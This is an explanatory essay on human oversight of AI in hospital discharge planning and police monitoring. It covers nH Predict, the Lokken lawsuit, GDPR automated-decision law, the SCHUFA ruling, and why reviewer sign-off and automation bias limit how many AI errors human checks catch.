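# Human Oversight and Accountability for AI in Hospital Discharge and Public Safety Monitoring

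## How AI is used in hospital discharge and public safety monitoring

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when patients can go home and to draft their discharge documents. Police forces, local authorities and security firms use it to pick out faces, weapons, vehicles and gunshots in video and audio. In both settings, software produces a draft, a score or an alert, and a clinician or an operator should examine it before a patient leaves or a patrol sets off. Some of this software applies ordinary statistics to a few facts about each patient, while some uses large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text.

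### The steps of a discharge

Discharge planning starts when the patient arrives. In NHS England's *Model discharge pathway*, the template for hospitals in England, a senior clinician reviews each new patient within 6 hours by day or 14 hours overnight. The team then records an expected date of discharge and the physical and functional criteria that this patient has to meet. A patient who leaves too early may deteriorate at home, while one who stays too long risks infection, delirium, falls and lost strength, and occupies a bed that someone in the emergency department needs.

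Clinicians judge whether a patient is fit to leave hospital. A consultant-led team reviews every patient on the ward each day, asking whether they still need care that only a hospital can give, where they will go next, and what is preventing them from leaving today. NHS England's default is criteria-led discharge, in which a senior clinician sets the criteria in advance and a nurse or therapist discharges the patient once the patient meets them. The English staff guidance, *Hospital discharge and community support* (2022), also requires that staff can contact the consultant directly about small departures from the written criteria.

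Other people plan the care after discharge. Therapists and social workers assess what help the patient will need, mostly after the patient is home, and a case manager may arrange transport and check that the medicines are ready. American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, divide the work similarly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person to develop the discharge plan or supervise its development, and requires the hospital to update the plan as the patient's condition changes.

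In medicines reconciliation, a pharmacist, doctor or nurse compares the medicines a patient took before admission with those the hospital has started, stopped or changed, and resolves each difference. NHS England expects this within 24 hours of admission, but treatment changes during a stay, so staff have to compare the lists again before the patient leaves. A doctor then writes a discharge summary for the patient's general practitioner (GP), covering the relevant events of the stay, instructions for each medicine and advice on what to do if something goes wrong.

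The last step is follow-up, often a telephone call in the first day or so after discharge. In Project RED, a discharge programme from Boston University, callers review the patient's health, medicines, appointments, home services and plan for what to do if a problem arises. The call can reveal a mistake in the discharge plan in time to correct it. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a quasi-randomised trial, supports the practice but discusses AI only as a future aid to callers.

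### Software along the discharge pathway

Among the uses of AI in hospital discharge, predicting the date comes earliest in the stay. At Grant Medical Center, an American hospital, a commercial tool estimates a discharge date from clinical notes, patient history and laboratory results, and the care team records whether it agrees. The hospital's chief operating officer, Jean Halpin, described the tool in TechTarget's *How can AI help predict, automate hospital discharge?* and put the reduction in excess stays at nearly 1,400 days. That figure comes from a satisfied customer and has no comparison group. Halpin also said that physical therapy, imaging and laboratory teams use the tool to choose which patients to see first. A predicted date can therefore affect a patient's care well before anyone decides on the discharge.

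*Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* found that models matched or outperformed clinicians at predicting how long patients would stay, particularly after emergency admissions. However, the clinicians were a weak benchmark because they recorded a predicted discharge date for fewer than 5% of admissions, and some of those dates had already passed.

A readmission risk score estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital, usually within 30 days, so that nurses can direct follow-up to those who need it most. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at a Taiwanese hospital from 2017 records and tested on 21,081 discharges from 2018. The model uses only age band, sex, length of stay, diagnosis group and destination. For a randomly chosen pair of discharges, one that ended in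 readmission and one that did not, the model gives the readmitted case the higher score about 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the hospital's existing rule and 50% for chance.

Much of that success came from one diagnosis category, for planned admissions and discharges, in which returns were easy to predict. The category accounted for 62.5% of the model's measured reliance on its inputs, and 74% of the 2018 discharges in it were followed by a return within 30 days, many of them probably for appointments. When the researchers removed the category and refitted the model, the 82% fell to 73%. The full model reached only 54% for patients going to a care facility. Staff also cannot tell from a risk score which kind of help would keep a patient at home. The hospital never used the score in care, and Po and colleagues want a trial period with the predictions hidden from staff before anyone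 acts on them.

Drafting tools use a language model to extract diagnoses, test results and events from the patient's record and turn them into a discharge summary for a doctor to review. Digital Health's *AI-assisted tool on FDP will help write hospital discharge letters* (2025) reports that a London hospital trust is developing one for the NHS. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* covers a pilot in which Stanford physicians tried another.

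### How far clinical agents have got

An AI agent is built on a language model, which on its own only returns text. The agent carries out several steps and can use other software, such as a patient record system. For example, it might open a patient's record, find the latest notes, write a summary, check the summary against those notes and file the result.

Voice agents make follow-up calls to patients. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) describes a language model that condenses the patient's record and earlier conversations into a list of tasks before a call. The agent works through the list in ordinary speech and should pass urgent cases, and those where it is uncertain, to a clinician. The paper classes scheduling and billing as low risk, reminders as moderate, and medical advice or triage (sorting patients by urgency) as high.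 A follow-up call can move through all three risk levels in a minute if a patient confirming an appointment mentions chest pain.

Some practices try to reduce risk by limiting the agent to asking questions. TechTarget's *Agentic AI meets specialty care* describes an agent at Michigan Orthopedic Center that asks surgical patients about pain, wounds and medicines and writes a summary for the clinical team. Clayton Dorenkamp, the surgeon behind the project, said the practice was not asking the AI for anything that requires a decision.

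Most hospital AI agents still do administrative and support work. Executives told Becker's Hospital Review, an American trade publication, that their agents mainly sort IT requests, answer staff questions, handle appointments and support documentation. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said high-stakes clinical use was at a very early stage, and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, was using agents for follow-up after discharge, but only in the departments trying them.

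AI agents took on somewhat more patient calls in late 2026. In November, Amazon's cloud business announced agents that handle routine calls, such as bookings and prescription requests, without staff (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). In December, Duke Cancer Institute was extending a voice agent to the nurse triage line at all eight of its sites, a use closer to clinical work, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). That figure measures workload, so a call that the agent wrongly kept from a nurse would improve it as much as one that it handled well.

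Evidence of safety lags behind these deployments. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviewed the field and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual work, with relatively little prospective testing in routine care. The most impressive figure that Adams and colleagues cite is medical advice that was more than 99% accurate across some 307,000 conversations, but the patients were simulated and the figure comes from a preprint that had not passed peer review.

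### From camera to patrol

Monitoring systems exist because cameras produce far more footage than people can watch. A camera or microphone feeds a detection model, which calculates how closely the signal resembles a face, object, sound or behaviour of interest. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system issues an alert. A human reviewer examines the image or recording, a dispatcher sends a patrol, and an officer at the scene decides what to do. One person may both review and dispatch. The officer often has less evidence than the reviewer or dispatcher, perhaps a description over the radio.

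*AI4Citizens*, an analysis by the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), describes a Norwegian research system called PACA. One model covers the people in the footage with solid silhouettes, leaving bags and weapons visible. Another model, trained on examples including fights, arson and road accidents, then searches the masked footage for departures from normal behaviour. The operator receives the place, time and duration of the incident and a confidence figure from 0 to 100%, watches the masked footage, and confirms or ignores the alert. The alert does not name a crime, because doing so would prejudge the people in the picture. PACA's developers built it for research and do not intend to deploy it, so it is an example of careful design, not evidence of how police control rooms work in practice.

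PACA is a form of crowd analysis, which also includes software that counts people and measures crowd density. Facial recognition instead converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for other faces. Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police are looking for, and the operator has to respond before the person has gone. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes an image from an earlier event, such as a still from a shop camera, and searches a collection of photographs for a matching face. The investigator usually has time to look for other evidence before approaching anyone.

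Weapon detection software searches video for the shape of a gun or knife, and some entrance scanners use other sensors to find concealed objects. Gunshot detection systems use microphones placed around a district. They distinguish shots from fireworks and backfiring engines by their sound, and estimate the location from small differences in when the noise reaches each microphone. Number-plate readers turn an image of a plate into text and check it against a list, such as one of stolen cars. A correct reading can still lead officers to the wrong driver if the list is out of date.

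Language models can describe a scene for an operator or let an investigator search hours of video by typing "man with a red rucksack". An agent could then fetch footage from neighbouring cameras, look up a vehicle and draft the message to the dispatcher. UNICRI recommends a separate impact assessment before developers add even automatic descriptions to a system like PACA. This caution seems right, because a language model can add a detail that was not in the footage, and an officer who hears only the description cannot tell.

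### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the system flags a patient who would have stayed well or a passer-by whom nobody is looking for. A false negative is a miss. Lowering the threshold for a flag produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Po and colleagues published risk tiers that show this trade-off. In 2018, 4,361 of the 21,081 discharges ended in readmission. Adding up their results for that year gives the following counts for three possible thresholds.

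| Flag scores at or above | Discharges flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1256 | 10,961 | 7,261 | 661 |
| 0.3014 | 4,690 | 2,150 | 1,821 |
| 0.7746 | 951 | 180 | 3,590 |

The model is the same in every row. The best row can't be chosen on statistics alone, because it depends on the consequences of each error and how many staff are available to respond. A false positive on a discharge ward may lead a nurse to make one unnecessary telephone call, while on a street it may lead police to stop an innocent person. PACA's developers chose a low threshold so that the authorities would miss fewer incidents, and the design depends on operators actually rejecting false alerts. UNICRI warns that the extra false alarms put privacy, peaceful assembly and the presumption of innocence at risk.

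Operators who check watchlist alerts have a harder job because few of the people scanned are on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It produces about 100 false alerts and 9 correct ones, so an operator who trusts every alert will be wrong more than nine times in ten.

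### Two constructed cases

Both of these cases are invented, though each uses only the kinds of tool described above.

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat raises her risk of stroke. She is admitted to hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and the doctors stop the drug. A specialist writes in the patient's notes that she should restart it on 14 March. On 6 March, a language model drafts her discharge summary, which includes the line "apixaban stopped on admission because of bleeding". Every statement in the draft is true, but the restart date is missing. A doctor with several other patients waiting to leave reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Her GP receives a summary that lists the drug as stopped and doesn't include an instruction to restart it. Nobody restarts the apixaban, and on 9 April she has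 a stroke.

In this hypothetical case, police are running live facial recognition outside a railway station, with a watchlist that includes a man wanted for robbery. A 29-year-old on his way home from work walks past the camera. The system scores his face just above the threshold for an alert and shows an operator his picture beside the wanted man's. The operator looks at the two pictures for a few seconds, decides they show the same man and radios two officers nearby. They stop the passer-by, search him and hold him for 25 minutes, until an identity check shows that he is someone else. The officers let him go without telling him that a computer match led to the stop.

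## When a recommendation becomes a decision

In both constructed cases, a person formally had the final say but did not change the software's output. A decision here means the choice that determines what happens to someone, such as whether a patient goes home, whether an insurer keeps paying for care, or whether officers stop a man in the street. An AI output can become a decision because the designers set it up that way, or gradually, as the person who is meant to make the choice stops making it.

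### Five degrees of delegation

The table sets out how much of a task an organisation can hand to a system.

| Degree | What the system does | What the person must still do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies a fact or estimate, such as a likely length of stay | Work out what it means and choose an action | Nothing changes |
| Recommends | Proposes a conclusion or action, such as a possible match | Accept or reject it, then act | Nothing changes |
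| Prepares for approval | Completes everything except the last step, such as sending a letter | Check the work and sign it off | The letter stays unsent |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | Notice, judge and intervene in time | The action goes ahead |
| Acts and reports | Carries out the action and tells someone afterwards | Review it and repair any harm | The action stands |

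The important difference is between a system that prepares an action for approval and one that acts unless stopped. A busy doctor who ignores a recommendation from the first delays a letter, but with the second, the same inattention lets the letter go out. Inaction can still be dangerous when approval is required, since an operator who ignores a correct weapon alert leaves an armed person unchallenged.

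The language model that left out the apixaban restart date drafted a summary for a doctor to approve. If the doctor had done nothing, no summary would have reached the GP. The facial recognition system at the station also made a recommendation, by showing the operator a possible match. If the operator had ignored it, the passer-by would have walked home.

A person formally made the decision in both cases. But the doctor judged only what was on the page, so the model determined which facts the GP would receive. The operator did compare two faces, but only for a few seconds. If operators in that control room pass on nearly every alert they see, the software is in effect sending the patrols, and the operator's check does little except delay them briefly.

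How people handle wrong outputs, and what happens to staff who disagree with the system, reveal more about whether a recommendation has become a decision than the rejection rate does. A low rejection rate alone does not prove that it has, because a very accurate system would give operators little to reject.

### nH Predict and the end of cover

Both points are in dispute in a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, reviews this care for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal Medicare benefits. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. The company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The patients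 in the suit needed care in places such as skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. A stay there depends on the insurer continuing to pay.

The families of two deceased patients filed the case now called *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in November 2023. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses the companies of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports the allegation that the model predicts a discharge date by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with 6 million earlier records. The plaintiffs, relying partly on reporting by the health news site STAT, allege that managers required staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined or dismissed those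 who departed from the predictions.

One per cent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If managers applied that target to each patient, staff could hardly depart from the prediction. If they applied it to an average over many patients, a member of staff could extend one stay and shorten another. This would put less pressure on staff, but the patient whose stay was shortened would still lose those days.

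Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a much more modest tool, a planning aid that would be a system that informs on the scale above. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow the patients and may approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors. The director reviews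 the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and, the insurer maintains, does not rely on nH Predict. According to the insurer, the prediction is meant to give families and staff time to arrange home care or safety equipment.

According to the memorandum, however, coordinators also use the predictions to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary, although the company stresses that the schedule is finally a matter for their clinical judgment. A prediction of 14 days instead of 21 could therefore bring forward the first review of whether to stop paying. The prediction could then affect the outcome even if the physician who refuses cover never saw it. Software that helps set review dates therefore does more than inform, even though a review date is not itself a denial and Medicare requires periodic assessments.

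Much of the press coverage has repeated a "90% error rate", which Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* attributes to the lawsuit. The number is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials untested by appeal. Patients with a strong case or a determined family are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because of documents that the first reviewer never had. The 90% is therefore not an error rate for the denials, and even less so for the model.

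The newsletter also cites federal investigators, who found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays were overturned, and 97% when naviHealth had processed the request. These rates suggest serious problems with the initial decisions, but the small difference between them makes it harder to blame naviHealth's algorithm in particular.

The plaintiffs have better evidence in a Senate staff report from October 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on disclosure, the report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Axios (2024) describes the finding as a yearly rise in refusals of prior authorization, an insurer's permission before care begins, while the insurer was automating the process. The timing fits the allegation, but much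 else may have changed when naviHealth took over the reviews. The company told the court that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they did so earlier. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare again in July 2026, after new reports from the federal health department's inspector general.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies almost every allegation but confirms some dates. Darlene Buckner's insurer refused her a place in a nursing facility on 15 November 2023 and approved it on appeal three days later. Frank Perry received notice on 10 May 2023 that his cover would end. That decision was reversed on 13 May, but he received a second notice on 15 May, and two appeals against it failed. After a notice like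 this, cover ends unless the patient, who is old, ill and in a nursing facility, gets the decision reversed.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' legal claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the case continue on the narrow contract question of whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. Even a verdict for the plaintiffs would therefore establish only that UnitedHealthcare broke that promise, without creating a general rule against letting software decide.

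The March 2026 disclosure order may matter more to outsiders than the verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. They must also disclose how they evaluated and paid the coordinators, and what their internal AI Review Board did. These records could show a gap between how much of the decision was formally delegated to the tool and how much was delegated in practice. The companies do not have to hand over the source code and data.

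*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because, at a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

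Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit. In a separate case against Cigna, the plaintiffs say a tool called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a physician formally approved each denial but could not have read any of the records. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members asked a California federal court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million.

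### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

AJMC reported that Senate staff recommended regulations to limit the influence of predictive technology on human decisions. Several states, including California and Arizona, have passed laws on this. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also bars insurers from using a tool that bases its output solely on group data, which is close to the main complaint about nH Predict.

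Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is shorter than California's law. It requires a medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A physician who skims the chart for half a minute and then follows the software has not relied "solely" on the software, if only barely. California's list of what the clinician must consider gives a regulator more to check, although an insurer that keeps poor records of its reviews would be hard to catch under either law.

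Neither statute would have helped Gene Lokken, even if he had lived in one of those states in 2026, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules similarly require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare also told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending post-hospital care, and that they must assess the patient's current condition before they stop paying.

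### What counts as "solely automated"

European law approaches the same problem through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent, but stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health or biometric data. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

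A system that prepares an action for an employee to approve can still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the approval is a formality. European data protection authorities took this position in guidance they adopted in 2018, rejecting a literal reading under which the article would not apply once an employee had approved the action. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

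In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

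A good argument for this wide reading is that, without it, the agency could say that it decided nothing while the bank said that a human had decided. The applicant could then get an explanation from neither, since the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The court also looked at how people use the score instead of at their job titles. If a low score nearly always leads to refusal, the agency has in substance already made the decision when it calculates the score.

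The argument against it is that a score's legal status now depends on how someone else uses it. An agency may supply the same figure to one bank that follows it blindly and another that treats it as one fact among many, and may be unable to tell them apart. "Draws strongly" is also vague. A discharge team that gives great weight to a readmission score, but has also examined the patient and spoken to the family, has evidence that a loan officer with a single number lacks. Treating every influential score as a decision would ignore the difference between informing and deciding, and might push hospitals to drop useful predictions or hold token reviews.

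The wide reading seems right when the recipient has little other evidence and rarely goes against the score. It is less convincing for a clinician at the bedside. The Court's concern about a gap in protection is also weaker when one hospital both calculates the score and acts on it, because the patient then has only one body to question.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people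 can learn of the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data, so hospitals gain less from the change than lenders do. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

The GDPR does not cover police processing of personal data to prevent or investigate crime, so separate rules apply. In the EU, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive forbids solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person or have an adverse legal effect on them, unless legislation authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. British police follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, to which the 2025 Act added the same test of meaningful involvement. The station operator would come under these police rules, while a supermarket guard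 watching the same kind of alert for the shop's own purposes would come under the GDPR.

### Systems that act first

Gunshot detection shows how a local policy can turn a recommendation into a decision. In ShotSpotter, a system sold by the American company SoundThinking, software first classifies a sound. A company employee then listens to the recording and, usually within a minute, either dismisses it or alerts the police. If a department's policy is to send a car to every alert, its dispatcher has no choice to make, and the last person to exercise real judgment is the SoundThinking employee, who has heard only a few seconds of sound.

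Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that officers found evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of their responses to these alerts. Officers usually arrived expecting gunfire and found no trace of it, though the other alerts were not necessarily false alarms, since people who fire guns tend to leave. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024, and New York renewed its contract for three years that December.

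Drones make the response faster still. In November 2024 New York's police introduced drones that fly from rooftop docks to some emergency calls and ShotSpotter alerts, with a remote pilot responsible for each flight. The alert is a recommendation if the pilot has to order the launch, but if a department links the alert directly to the launch, the drone flies unless the pilot calls it back. An unnecessary flight is less dangerous than an unnecessary armed patrol, and officers may see from the footage that no response is needed. However, the drone also films people along its route who have no connection with the alert.

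In medicine, the clearest example of a system that acts and reports is Doctronic's AI, which Utah allowed to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions in a pilot announced in January 2026. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own, and it is supposed to refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

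Utah's design usefully makes the move to less human review explicit and ties it to evidence, but the evidence is thin. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That would mean up to about 120 serious errors in 10,000 unsupervised renewals.

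## What human oversight requires

Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person understand, reject, correct or stop what an AI system does. Both stages of Utah's prescription pilot fit this definition. Doctors first approve every renewal, so they can prevent a wrong one. Later they see only the cases the system refers to them, and might never hear of a wrong renewal.

### Approving, supervising and setting the rules

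A "human in the loop" must approve each action before it takes effect, like a doctor who signs every discharge summary or an operator who must confirm a face match before officers move. A "human on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself, and steps in when needed, like a remote pilot who recalls a drone after an automatic launch. In hospitals this supervision often comes after the event. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina et al., 2026) describes on-the-loop systems as ones that act without prior review while staff look at selected cases later. Later review works when mistakes are slow to do harm. A nurse who reads the transcript of an automated follow-up call the next morning can still correct a wrong appointment, but may be too late if the patient described a heart attack and the voice agent missed it.

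People also oversee a system by deciding which tasks it may do, where the alert threshold lies, when it must hand a case to a person and who can switch it off. These rules affect every patient and passer-by, though the people who set them never meet those individuals. If the hospital in the apixaban case had required every draft to list each stopped medicine with a restart date or the words "do not restart", the gap would have been visible on the page, even to a tired doctor.

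### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and sets out four conditions a person must meet to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four well enough for the setting they work in.

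Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. It excludes what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody will consider. A doctor signing summaries late in a shift has a lot of causal power, since she can edit the draft or refuse to sign it. A control-room operator also has it if officers wait for his decision, but he has only a pseudo-option if local policy requires a car to be sent to every alert regardless of his judgment.

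Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The doctor can open the whole record in a few clicks, but if she is covering another team's patients, she may not know that a specialist wrote a restart date in it, and nothing in the draft suggests that a date is missing. The operator sees two faces and perhaps a score. Unless someone has told him how often alerts at that score are wrong, he cannot know how much to doubt a strong resemblance.

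Self-control, in this framework, is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. A doctor in the twelfth hour of her shift may intend to check every medicine but find that she has read the same line three times. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A public safety operator on a quiet night is in much the same position. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this partly as a fault in the job and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

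The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone with bad motives fails it, but conflicts between roles are probably a more common problem. The doctor, for example, also has to free beds for patients waiting in the emergency department. The operator may be hoping to find the wanted man because his colleagues will remember an arrest.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, an employer who denies reviewers the time or information they need makes them both less effective and less responsible for what they miss. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's own perceptions. In its experiment, participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than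 those who had one.

The framework is useful for identifying what a particular check lacks. It can't predict how many errors the check will catch, because "well enough" has no numerical threshold and a rested, informed, well-meaning doctor can still overlook a line.

### The argument for sign-off

Sign-off is the recorded act by which a person approves an AI output and takes it as their own. The case for it as a safeguard depends on four premises:

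1. A person sees each output before it takes effect.
2. That person can tell a correct output from a wrong one.
3. They have the time and authority to reject a wrong one.
4. They do reject it.

If all four requirements were always met, no wrong output would take effect. In practice each is met only to some degree, and the shortfalls multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor sees every draft, would recognise 70% of serious errors if she checked properly, has time to check 60% of the drafts properly, and corrects 90% of the errors she recognises. She would catch about 38% of the serious errors. This check is worth having, but a hospital would be badly mistaken to rely on it to catch nearly everything.

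**Seeing each output.** The first premise is the easiest to satisfy, but an operator who reviews every alert still won't see the wanted man whom the camera failed to flag. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two errors that automation encourages: failing to act because the system gave no alert, and following a wrong output despite evidence against it. Sign-off gives the reviewer no chance to prevent the first error. AI agents leave more unseen, since a doctor may approve the final text without seeing which notes the agent opened and which it skipped.

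Human oversight requires people to tell an algorithm's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green found that most of the evidence contradicts this. In the studies he reviewed, people followed inaccurate recommendations and discounted accurate ones. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its output is a popular remedy, but it sometimes made people trust wrong outputs more.

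Green also repeats the old puzzle that organisations usually buy an automated system because it does a task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A doctor can check a draft discharge summary by comparing its dose with the one on the medicines chart. The second premise is therefore more plausible for drafted documents than for risk scores, provided that the doctor opens the chart. Face matches fall in between, because the operator can compare the pictures, but two strangers may look alike and only an identity check can confirm who the person is. Green's own evidence also includes exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk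 to children.

**Time and authority.** If checking one summary properly against the record takes ten minutes, checking twenty takes three hours and twenty minutes. A hospital that bought a drafting tool to save doctors' time has little reason to set aside those hours for checking. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians' review often shrinks to a cursory approval under time pressure and institutional constraints. They add that in many poorer countries, where each clinician has far more patients, a safeguard that assumes someone is always available is unrealistic and may increase risk.

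Formal authority to reject an output is also less useful if exercising it brings extra work or legal risk. *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool is right, the doctor may be liable for a late diagnosis. Sterz and colleagues expect a similar effect wherever staff must file a report after each override. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, 2026) therefore lists time and authority as separate requirements, alongside knowledge of the system and a practical ability to intervene.

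**Rejecting wrong outputs.** The fourth premise fails most often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is usually right, and that people become careless after a long run without bad consequences. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for the bias, and improving the software can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

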